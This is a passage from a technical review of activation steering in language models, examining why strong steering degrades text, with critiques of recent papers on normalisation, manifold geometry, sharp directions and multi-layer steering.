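The methods differed more clearly on other tests. Over ten-turn conversations, fixed addition towards compassion raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 0.04 to 0.18, while mirroring kept it stable. Steering towards honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points with mirroring, from 82% to 79%, but by about 13 points with fixed addition and 16 with a fixed target. The fixed target lowered accuracy most because this model's representations of ordinary text fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method moved many tokens that needed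 no correction.

Mirroring also restored less honesty, so weaker steering may account for some of what it preserved. But weaker steering doesn't explain the compassion results in Qwen3.6 27B, where mirroring scored 78 and fixed addition 71, with coherence at 95 for both. Leaving tokens unchanged when they don't need steering therefore seems to help in itself.

A uniform angular target has a similar problem. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that it turns tokens most when they have little to do with the concept. The paper therefore scales each token's target by how strongly the token already aligns with the steering direction.

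### Does the concept crowd out everything else?

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little room left for other information, and that extra length makes more room. They did not test this directly.

The geometry gives it some support. Addition leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to s unchanged, whereas rotation shrinks it to keep the total length constant. Rotating from c = 0 to 0.7 shrinks that part to 71% of its original length, and scaling the result by 1.2 brings it back to 86%. The direction of that part also matters. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept c and the length fixed but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by about another 22%.

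Enlarging the stream multiplies the concept and everything else by the same factor, so their shares don't change and normalisation gives the next block almost exactly the same input as before. Any benefit has to come from the balance between the stream and what later blocks add to it. The outputs of those blocks don't grow with the stream, so enlarging it by a factor of 1.2 is equivalent to shrinking every later output by a sixth. This might stop later outputs from obscuring the remaining information, as the crowding hypothesis would suggest, or it might just reduce the influence of blocks that are responding badly to an unusual input.

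One test would be to rotate activations by the same angle towards random directions. If crowding is the problem, these rotations should do about as much damage as rotating towards the concept, because the random directions take up the same share of the activation. Another test would be to train classifiers on the final layers to identify something unrelated to the concept, such as the subject of the passage. Under crowding, their accuracy should fall as c rises and recover when the activation is enlarged. If enlarging the activation improves perplexity but not the classifiers' accuracy, quieter later blocks would be the better explanation.

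*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing some of the harm to steering that shifts attention away from the tokens the model was focusing on. Removing the part of the vector that causes this shift shortened it only slightly and kept over 95% of the steering effect. If the shift is the main cause of the harm, the trimmed vector should do much less damage than the original at the same c and the same length.

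## Whether incoherence means leaving the region of normal activations

A popular explanation for the damage from strong steering is that it pushes activations "off the manifold", out of the region where they lie when the model processes ordinary text. If that is right, the strength at which a model stops making sense measures the distance to the edge of the region, and repeating the measurement in many directions would map the region's shape. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

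1. During ordinary processing, the activations at a layer occupy a small part of the available space.
2. The later layers learned to read activations from that part of the space, and they work reliably only there.
3. A long enough push in a straight line takes an activation out of it.
4. Therefore, when steered text becomes incoherent, the activations have left the region.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. They imply that leaving the region causes incoherence, but not that it is the only cause. Mahaut and Franzon showed with Pythia models that a model can fall into loops without steering, on activations it normally produces. Incoherent text is evidence that the activations have left the region only once a researcher has ruled out the other causes.

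### How well the premises hold

The claim that normal activations occupy a limited region is safe if it means only that most conceivable activations never occur. Many papers make the stronger claim that this region is a smooth, curved surface with few dimensions. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) explicitly decline to claim this in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, although their method follows curved paths. Their activations came from a few hundred facts per task, each phrased in about 21 ways, which gives a finite set of clusters. They claim only that a smooth approximation is useful for steering.

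Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure the curvature. For each of four concepts, including power-seeking, they trained networks to compress a language model's activations into a few coordinates. For 500 pairs of activations, they then divided the length of the shortest path through the learned region by the straight-line distance. They expected ratios near 1 in a flat region, but many were well above 1. However, their formula measures the path in the units of the original activations and the straight line in the compressed coordinates. If compression shrank everything to a fifth of its size, the ratio would be 5 even in a flat region. The path length also grows where the trained networks disagree, so sparse data can raise the ratio too.

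The evidence is mixed on whether later layers need normal activations to produce coherent text. Very strong steering does make text incoherent, as we would expect if they did. But Golden Gate Claude stayed fluent with its bridge feature clamped far above its normal range. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, lengthening strongly rotated activations reduced the damage, even though it moved their lengths further from normal. Later layers can evidently process some activations that ordinary text never produces. The strength at which text becomes incoherent therefore marks the limit of what those layers can process properly, which may lie well outside the region of normal activations.

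A long enough push leaves any region of normal activations that has an edge, whatever the region's shape. If a concept lies along a straight line with a normal range from 0 to 5, a push to 50 leaves that range. If the concept lies along a curve, a straight push leaves it sooner because the curve bends away. Both pushes end in unusual activations, so even if incoherence did mark the edge of the region, it wouldn't show that the region is curved.

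### Fitting a curve to the decline

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the argument into formulas and fitted them to data. They used two prepared answers to each question, one that shows the steered concept (A₊) and one that shows its opposite (A₋). If the request is for a restaurant review, one answer might praise the food and the other criticise it. At each steering strength, they calculated the probability that the model would write each answer, and combined the two probabilities in two ways:

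preference log-odds = log [ P(A₊) / P(A₋) ]

utility log-odds = log [ (P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)) ]

Preference is the model's leaning towards the concept. Utility is meant to measure its ability to do the task, whichever side it takes. Suppose the unsteered model gives the praising answer a probability of 0.06 and the critical one 0.02. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.1, and the utility log-odds are log (0.08/0.92), or −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −4.6.

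The lost probability has gone to other answers. The formula doesn't distinguish a string of random words from an equally good review in different words, so utility can fall without the output becoming incoherent.

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking, and ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark. Preference changed in proportion to steering strength at first, then its curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero steering strength, fell gradually in both directions, and levelled off.

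To explain these shapes, they assume that every activation has a "validity" between 0 and 1, which is how well the later layers can decode it, and that validity falls with distance from the normal region. They model the average validity at strength α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line of steering meets the region, L sets how far validity extends, and p sets how steeply it falls beyond that. All three can differ between positive and negative strengths. With α₀ = 0, L = 25 and p = 1, validity is 0.96 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 5 and 0.06 at 20. The log-odds then follow:

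utility log-odds = c·D(α) + b

preference log-odds = (kα + c′)·D(α) + b′

The number k measures how far the steering vector points along the model's direction for the preference, and the other letters are constants. Steering affects preference through both kα and the loss of validity, but affects utility only through the loss of validity.

The formulas fit the measurements closely. For difference-of-means vectors, Xu and colleagues report an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) of 0.95 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

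This is good evidence that the decline is smooth, but weak evidence that a manifold causes it. Each curve has eight or nine adjustable numbers. In the formula for preference, kα·D(α) is proportional to α^(1−2p) at high strengths, so it keeps rising if p is below ½, levels off if p is ½ and falls back towards zero if p is above ½. The formula could therefore have fitted well whether preference rose, flattened or collapsed. Xu and colleagues also use separate validity functions for preference and utility. Requiring a single function for both would be a stricter test, because a steered activation has only one distance from the region.

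The normalisation account of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which does not involve a manifold, predicts much the same shapes. In this account, prediction error also grows roughly with α² at low strengths and levels off at high ones. When α₀ is 0 and α is small, D(α) is approximately 1 − pα²/L, which has the same dependence on α².

Predicting new data is harder than fitting old data. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them to test questions, the results for difference-of-means vectors varied:

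| Model and questions | R², preference | R², utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A negative value means that the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. The utility curves mostly transferred well, so the decline is fairly regular across questions. This regularity is useful for choosing a steering strength, but it would also be expected under the normalisation account.

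Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, a method for training steering vectors. Its objective keeps the loss low on both prepared answers, which protects utility, and adds a penalty when the preference log-odds fall short of a chosen margin. On AxBench, a judge model rated the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For Gemma, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the best rival vector and 1.06 for difference of means. For Qwen, SPLIT scored 1.65 and the best rival 1.64. When the researchers trained some of Gemma's weights instead of a vector, SPLIT scored slightly below the best rival. The objective has no term for distance from a manifold, so its gains show only that training a vector to preserve task performance helps, which would be true on almost any account of the damage.

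### The weekday circle

An experiment on days of the week gives much more direct evidence that steering in a straight line can leave a curved region. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) put 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token.

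They reduced each activation to 64 coordinates, along the directions in which the activations varied most, and averaged the coordinates across questions with the same answer. This gave seven points, one for each day of the week, which lay around a loop in calendar order. They then drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the points.

They repeated the procedure with the model's outputs, using the probability of each of the seven days and of everything else combined. They took the square root of each probability before fitting the curve, to make ordinary distances meaningful. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. Months formed loops as well, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

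An idealised circle with a radius of 1 and the seven days spaced evenly around it shows why the shape matters. Monday and Tuesday are 0.90 apart along the circle and 0.87 apart in a straight line. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle but only 1.95 apart in a straight line. The midpoint of that line is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so an activation there doesn't clearly represent any of them.

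Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's activation with each of 50 points along a route between two days. On the curved route from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On the straight route, it jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight routes, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

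The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the curve of outputs. The departure scores add up how far the steered outputs were from that curve, so lower scores are better.

| Concept | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Departure, curved route | Departure, straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
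| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The paths they found bent much like the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve matched these paths with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This is a valuable check because the search targets came from the outputs, not from the fitted activation curve.

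The steering comparison was somewhat uneven. On the curved route, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 coordinates and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight route, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which erased whatever else the prompt had contributed.

Oozeer and colleagues confined both routes to the 64 coordinates in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the difference between them almost disappeared. For weekdays, the departure scores (on a different scale) were 0.1014 for the straight route and 0.1011 for the curved one. But neither route steered the model well, since a weekday was the most probable token at fewer than 5% of the points along either route. The months comparison is a little more informative, because both routes always ended with the target month as the most probable token. The straight route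 scored 0.112 and the curved one 0.115.

Their own method learns its paths from the model's output probabilities. It reduced the departure score to 0.0085 on weekdays, but on ages it scored 0.53, compared with 0.19 for the straight route. This method also replaces the whole activation, so replacement alone needn't produce unnatural outputs. The uneven comparison may therefore not explain all of Wurgaft and colleagues' result. The weekday circle seems well supported, but it is less certain how much steering around it helps.

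### From the circle to strong steering

Even if the steering result holds up fully, it concerns a straight path from Monday that stops at Thursday, while strong steering continues past Thursday. On the idealised circle, starting at Monday and adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector twice puts the activation 2.9 from the centre, nearly three times the radius. Its direction from the centre is still within 9 degrees of Thursday's. If later layers determine the day from the angle, the model would still output "Thursday".

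In this example, the overshooting activation is easier to read than the ambiguous one halfway between Monday and Thursday, even though it is 1.9 from the nearest point on the circle and the ambiguous one is only 0.8 away. This shows that an activation further from a curved region can damage the output less. It doesn't prove that this happens in Llama, because a real model's later layers do more than read an angle.

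The failures differ too. A jump from Monday to Thursday is a wrong one-word answer that needn't involve a loop, a fixation or a broken sentence. The increase in unrelated tokens near the middle of a route is closer to incoherence, but Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token and didn't generate longer text.

Days, months, letters and ages also have a natural order and a known set of values, whereas a topic such as the Eiffel Tower or a trait such as sycophancy has no obvious sequence of neighbours to pass through. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and suggest that such concepts might involve several geometric structures or a different kind of object. Their result does extend beyond concepts with a fixed everyday order. When a long prompt arranged arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid, the model's activations formed a matching surface,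 with correlations of 0.99 for distances along the surface and 0.90 for straight-line distances. But the grid was also a neat structure that the researchers knew in advance.

### Curvature in artificial data

Raval and colleagues isolated the effect of curvature by using artificial data whose curvature they could set. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in a 512-dimensional space and tried two methods of moving points from one group towards the other. The first adds a straight vector. The second, Curveball steering, maps the points into new coordinates built from products of the original ones, in which a curved path can become straight. It moves the points in those coordinates, then maps the result back.

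The experiment varied the curvature from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Straight steering and Curveball performed alike when curvature was below 2. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the sphere, and above 10 it pushed them about three times as far away as Curveball did. In 72.9% of the settings, Curveball also brought points about as close to the target group as straight steering did, or closer.

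However, the test varies the sphere's size as well as its curvature. Raval and colleagues set the radius to 10 divided by the curvature, so it shrinks 200-fold across the range while the steering strengths stay the same. Relative to the sphere's size, the straight method therefore pushes much further on the most curved spheres. The results confirm that a long straight push leaves a small, tightly curved surface, but they can't show that leaving it makes text incoherent, because the test involves no language model or text.

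Results on two small language models were mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball raised the probability of power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But in free text from the same model, Curveball raised a judge's rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for straight steering. In Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball raised the rudeness score more than straight steering did, by 100 points compared with 61. All of these scores measure the steered behaviour, so a method could do well on them while damaging the text.

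### Sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use "curvature" in a different sense. They measure how abruptly the model's output responds when the steering vector changes, which is a property of the later layers and not of the region where activations lie. Their starting point is a loss:

L(v) = −log P(target token)

The target token signals the desired behaviour when it opens the reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Azizi and colleagues average this loss over 12 prompts and estimate its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the entries of v. For a unit vector e, eᵀHe is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as v moves along e. The 15 directions in which the loss curves most are the "sharp" ones. They subtract the components along these directions from an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

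That part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but removing it had large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it made the gap between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities three to four times smaller. Free text scored better on the intended behaviour in all 25 comparisons, across three models and three behaviours. For example, the score for positive sentiment in Mistral 7B rose from 0.67 to 0.97 at layer 13. In tests of refusal, steering along the sharp part alone at a strength of 5 made 70–100% of the output incoherent.

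This is evidence against the idea that distance from the normal region causes the damage. The cleaned vector keeps at least 97% of the original's length and points in almost the same direction, so it moves an activation nearly as far. If distance caused the damage, the two vectors should be about equally harmful.

A defender of the manifold could reply that the region is so thin along the sharp directions that even a small component crosses its edge. Azizi and colleagues found that the sharp directions overlap with the 15 directions of greatest variation in the activations about as little as random directions would. This doesn't settle whether the region is thin along the sharp directions, because thousands of other directions remain. Measuring how much ordinary activations vary along each sharp direction would settle it. Without that measurement, the defender is defining the edge of the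 region by the model's sensitivity rather than by where activations lie.

### Bad vectors and entangled concepts

A simpler explanation of these results is that the original vectors were poor estimates. Azizi and colleagues built each one from only 20 pairs of examples, and an average over so few pairs can easily contain components unrelated to the behaviour. Increasing the steering strength amplifies those components too. The damage would then result from how the researchers built the vectors, and would be little evidence of how the model represents the concept.

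*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) offers some support. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. But the paired differences could also point in different directions because the examples are noisy or inconsistent, even if a straight direction represents the behaviour perfectly. He measured reliability by how consistently steering shifted answers, so the link to incoherence is indirect.

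More data would not help if the concepts are entangled, so that the direction for one overlaps with directions the model uses for something else, such as grammar or ending its output. Even a perfectly estimated vector for flattery would then disturb the grammar. An overlap with one of the repetition features that Yao, Yang and colleagues found would promote loops, whether or not the activation had left its normal region.

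Xu and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They take the steering vector to be at right angles to the direction for utility, which is why strength appears in their utility formula only inside D(α). Without that assumption, the formula becomes

utility log-odds = (c + gα)·D(α) + b

where g is the overlap between the steering vector and the utility direction. Even if validity never fell and D stayed at 1, utility would now fall steadily in one direction of steering and rise in the other.

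Some evidence fits this better than the original formula. Xu and colleagues observed that a small amount of steering can raise utility above its unsteered level, which an overlap would predict for one of the two signs. They suggest instead that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold, which is strange because the manifold is supposed to be where unsteered activations lie. Steering that caused loops in one direction but not the other also looks like entanglement, but a manifold can explain it too if its edge is nearer on one side. Xu and colleagues allow for this by fitting each side separately.

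A single overlap of this kind can't explain why utility eventually falls when steering in either direction. At high strengths, something else probably contributes, either further overlaps or the steering vector outweighing the prompt's influence. To test whether entanglement contributes, a researcher could remove a steering vector's overlap with known repetition features, restore the vector's length, and compare the original and edited vectors at the same relative dose. If the edited vector caused less repetition, that would suggest entanglement plays a part.

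### Measuring distance without reading the output

Leaving the manifold can explain incoherence only if we can detect it without looking at the text. Xu and colleagues inferred both α₀ and L from the probabilities of the answers, so their distances can't independently explain why those probabilities fell.

In principle, researchers could measure this directly by recording activations at the steered layer on a large, varied sample of ordinary text, then calculating how far each steered activation is from its nearest neighbours in the sample. They would compare these distances with the same distances for ordinary activations left out of the sample. The sample's variety matters because the boundary of the normal region depends on whether activations from unusual text, such as a page of repeated letters, count as normal.

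Wang, Yang and colleagues found that repeating text has its own region of internal states, so activations recorded late in a steered answer could be unusual because the text is already bad. Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, avoids this problem.

Distance from normal activations also grows with steering strength almost automatically, and so does incoherence, so the two will correlate across strengths even if neither causes the other. A more useful test is to hold the relative dose fixed and check whether activations that end up further from normal produce worse text. Louapre's Eiffel Tower model provides an example, because the same coefficient ruined its answer to "Who are you?" but not its answer about starting a business. If leaving the normal region explains the difference, steering should have moved the activations for "Who are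 you?" further from the nearest normal activations than it moved those for the business question.

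## What failures at one layer say about how concepts are spread across layers

The usable range of steering strengths may also be narrow because most steering changes only one layer. When a model reads about the Eiffel Tower, signs of the tower appear at many layers. Steering at one layer instead gives the later layers a combination that ordinary text never produces, with a strong tower signal and none of the usual build-up from earlier layers. If so, a weak push has little effect because nothing else in the network reinforces it, and a push strong enough to work alone makes the text repetitive or incoherent. A narrow usable range would then be evidence that the model spreads the concept across layers.

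Louapre raised a similar idea when he wondered whether activating one tower feature without the others was making his model less fluent. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, also start from the view that a single layer captures only part of a concept. Researchers can test the argument by checking whether dividing the same total push among several layers widens the range of strengths at which the concept appears in acceptable text.

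### How much one layer contributes

Steering one layer also affects later layers, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that steering the residual stream at layer 17 caused a large deviation that persisted through the later layers. This deviation was 10 to 100 times larger than the one caused by steering attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head attends to.

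A vector carried forward may still differ from what a later layer would normally contain. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes steering vectors that researchers trained separately at each layer to improve a model's reasoning. An early vector shifted a later layer's activations in a direction nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that later layer. Steering worked about equally well at different layers, though, so this apparent mismatch didn't do much harm.

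In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give figures that seem to support the argument. They showed a Llama model ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation, either correctly paired or shuffled so that "dog" might go with the Spanish for "cat". While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt. Doing this at one layer gave less than 2% of the improvement they got from doing it at that layer and every later one. A steering vector at the same layer produced 82% of that improvement, but it was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. For a Qwen model changing verbs to the past tense, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference and produced 54% of the improvement.

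At these layers, a change of natural size did almost nothing, and only a very large one worked. But replacing every later activation would recover the correct answer however the model stored the task, because it also replaces the last activation, from which the model computes its answer. Shih and colleagues also intervened early, at layers 7 and 8. The last token may not have received much information about the task by then, and later attention blocks would still have moved that information there from the shuffled examples. The result could therefore mean that the information arrives later, rather than that many layers hold it together.

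### Eight Eiffel Tower features

Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They came from layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27, the only ones with published autoencoders. He kept features whose strongest examples clearly concerned the tower and discarded those for Paris, towers in general or tokens such as "E". He then left out the eleven features in layers 3, 7 and 27 because middle layers are more likely to represent abstract concepts.

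He first steered two features, at layers 15 and 19, and then all eight in layers 11 to 23. Fluency and instruction following were better than when he steered one feature, but the model mentioned the tower slightly less, and the combined score was only marginally better.

One possible reason is redundancy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained on separate layers can learn the same direction repeatedly, because it persists in the residual stream. In one example, a single feature that spanned layers could replace a chain of seven features. Louapre noticed that his features at layers 15 and 19 shared several of their strongest examples, which fits this explanation. Steering both would then mostly add more of the same direction.

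The features could instead be complementary, each supplying something the others lack. Steering eight should then have helped more than it did, unless the search for good strengths failed, which is quite possible. Each trial required generating and judging text, and an answer's combined score was zero if any of its three ratings was zero. Louapre used a search method designed for noisy measurements, but eight strengths are much harder to tune than one. The score could also rise when the answers mentioned the tower less, because fluency and instruction following tend to improve together.

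Recording the later features' activity while steering only layer 15 would help distinguish these explanations. If the tower features at layers 19 and 23 became as active as they are on ordinary text about the tower, they would be redundant. If they stayed inactive, a better search might still find a combination that works. Louapre proposes this kind of monitoring but didn't do it.

His test is weak evidence against the argument because it compared the best settings that each search found, while the prediction is about how wide the usable range is. Even if the layers represented the tower redundantly, the concept would still be spread across them, since it would be readable at all seven even if steering at more than one brought no benefit.

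### Features that span layers

Crosscoders can help to distinguish one feature that persists from several that work together. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, it learns a single set of features for several layers. Each feature has one activity, f, and a separate direction, d, at each layer. For layers 15 and 19, this gives:

x(15) ≈ b(15) + f₁d₁(15) + f₂d₂(15) + …

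x(19) ≈ b(19) + f₁d₁(19) + f₂d₂(19) + …

d₁(15) and d₁(19) should be almost the same if the model writes the tower concept into the residual stream once and leaves it unchanged, but they should differ if later layers add to it or transform it.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the first crosscoder report, in 2024, found features with substantial directions at most layers, and some of these directions changed gradually with depth. The report allowed for two explanations of this pattern. Several layers might form such a feature jointly, or one layer might form it and later layers amplify it.

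Joint formation is related to what *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) calls cross-layer superposition, in which a few features at different layers are active together and jointly encode one concept. The argument depends on concepts being distributed this way, and finding a tower feature in every layer's dictionary isn't enough to establish that.

### Sixteen small pushes

Steering more layers can easily make the text worse. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered layers 0 to 15 of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. They built each layer's vector from the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned copy of the model and those of the original. A judge model scored the coherence of answers to 313 prompts from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 passed.

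| Strength | Answers that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4 |

One answer at strength 3 opened with the same formatting tag four times. The strength in the table applies to each layer separately, and pushes add up along the residual stream, so sixteen modest pushes can add up to a very large one. The repetition therefore doesn't show that spreading a push across layers is unhelpful.

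The length of the vectors' sum depends on whether they point the same way. The next table gives this length after sixteen layers, assuming each vector has length 1 and ignoring how the model's own blocks respond.

| Rule for the strength at each layer | Strength | All in the same direction | All at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for one layer | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Divided by the square root of 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
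| Divided by 16 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.25 |

If Cao and colleagues' vectors were equally long, steering at a strength of 3 would add a total of 12 to 48 times the length of one vector. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the first two rules in the table. Dividing by the square root of the number of steered layers keeps the total constant only if the vectors are at right angles. Vectors for the same concept at neighbouring layers often point in similar directions, and then the total still grows.

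Cao and colleagues also steered with vectors from a different fine-tuning run, using only layers 22 to 25. At strength 3, all 313 answers to the same prompts passed. This may be because they steered fewer layers, but those layers were also deeper, and the vectors may have been shorter.

Changing the number of steered layers can control how strongly steering affects a model. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the total change in the model's internal state grew smoothly as the researchers steered more layers, but levelled off almost immediately when they raised the steering strength.

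*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to limit the build-up. At each layer, a classifier estimates how closely the activation resembles those from text with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text, and the method scales the push by that estimate. If earlier pushes have moved the activation away from toxicity, later ones are weaker.

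### What to hold equal

Matching the final total isn't quite enough, because the stream's activations also get longer with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation's typical length roughly equals its layer number. Suppose one model receives a push of 8 at layer 15, and another four pushes of 2 in the same direction at layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. The table shows the accumulated push divided by the unsteered activation length.

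| Layer | One push of 8 | Four pushes of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 19 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 23 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both models have the same total, but the relative dose peaks at 0.53 in the first and 0.35 in the second. The lower peak could explain a wider usable range in the second model, even if that model computed the concept at a single layer.

Steering vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, so *SteerCheck* (2026) matches them by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens. The same procedure could work for comparing steering at one layer with steering at several. A researcher would adjust both interventions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, then check which one brought out more of the concept.

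Crosscoders offer one way to choose the vectors for such a test. To make a feature active at layers 15 and 19, one would add f·d(15) at layer 15 but only f·(d(19) − d(15)) at layer 19, because the residual stream already carries f·d(15). The steered activations would then follow the feature's normal path through the layers. If concepts depend on consistency across several layers, this should allow stronger steering than adding a vector at a single layer that causes the same disturbance.

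### One layer against several

Existing comparisons change too many things at once to settle how concepts are spread across layers. Saadatinia and colleagues came fairly close to a direct test. Their method links sparse-autoencoder features at successive layers if they are active on the same inputs and point in similar directions, then keeps the links most specific to a behaviour. It averages the linked features' directions at each layer and adds these averages at up to four layers in Gemma 2 2B or five in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

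They also tested a version restricted to one middle layer. Each cell below gives the reduction in the behaviour, then the perplexity of the steered text divided by that of the unsteered text. A ratio well above 1 suggests incoherence, and a ratio near 0 suggests repetition.

| Model and behaviour | Several layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.054 / 1.04 | Outside the accepted perplexity range |
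| Gemma, toxicity | 0.075 / 1.06 | 0.057 / 0.94 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.128 / 1.49 | 0.193 / 1.04 |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.090 / 0.12 | 0.090 / 0.12 |

The Gemma results favour steering several layers. The sycophancy result is notable because the one-layer version failed with a total push that was probably smaller, since both versions used the same strength. But on Llama, steering one layer reduced sycophancy more and did less damage. The Llama toxicity results are identical for the two versions. Their ratio of 0.12 probably means the text was repetitive, although the study accepted ratios as low as 0.01. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that coordinating several layers is necessary, but the Llama results don't support this.

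In the same study, adding ordinary contrastive vectors at the layers used by the study's own method did not reduce the behaviour any further, and fluency collapsed. Steering at more layers therefore doesn't help by itself, and any advantage depends on which vectors are added.

Two other studies differ on whether steering at several layers works better than steering at one. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), which compares ways to make models answer in a chosen language, found that a method called LISECO generally did better than a difference-of-means vector applied at one layer. LISECO worked best at very low strength across all or most layers, while the single vector worked best in the last third of the layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that one well-chosen direction at one layer outperformed Linear-AcT, which transforms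 activations at several layers, in all 12 of its tests. Both studies compare different methods as well as different numbers of layers, and the language study didn't match the total amount of steering.

### Three attention heads

Some behaviours seem to come from a small part of the network. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that produce a persona, such as a humorous, sycophantic or evil one. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each head's output and measured how much each head contributed to the combined vector for its attention block.

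In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the same three attention heads in layer 20 stood out for all six personas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 1,024 heads in total, three heads in layer 14 stood out. Izawa and colleagues call both sets style modulation heads.

Izawa and colleagues compared steering the three heads with steering the whole residual stream. They varied the strength at each location and calculated the average trait score that steering could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. This is a good way to judge usable ranges because using the same coherence threshold avoids the need to match steering strengths. Steering the heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For humor on Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of a layer and 29.6 for steering it just after the attention block.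 On Llama, the exceptions were the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, where steering the stream after attention worked better. For hallucination, that method scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to the residual stream, because it mixes information from every earlier component. However, their equations suggest that where the vector is added doesn't matter. The attention block multiplies each head's output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream, so adding a fixed vector to a head's output also adds a fixed vector to the stream. Head steering is ordinary residual steering with a vector built from three heads' contributions, without whatever else the usual average contains. The gain looks much like the one Azizi and colleagues obtained by removing the harmful part of a vector.

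A narrow range of usable steering strengths is weak evidence that a concept is spread across layers. In these models, a poor vector was enough to make the range narrow when steering the residual stream for humour, even though a few heads at one layer could produce the trait well.

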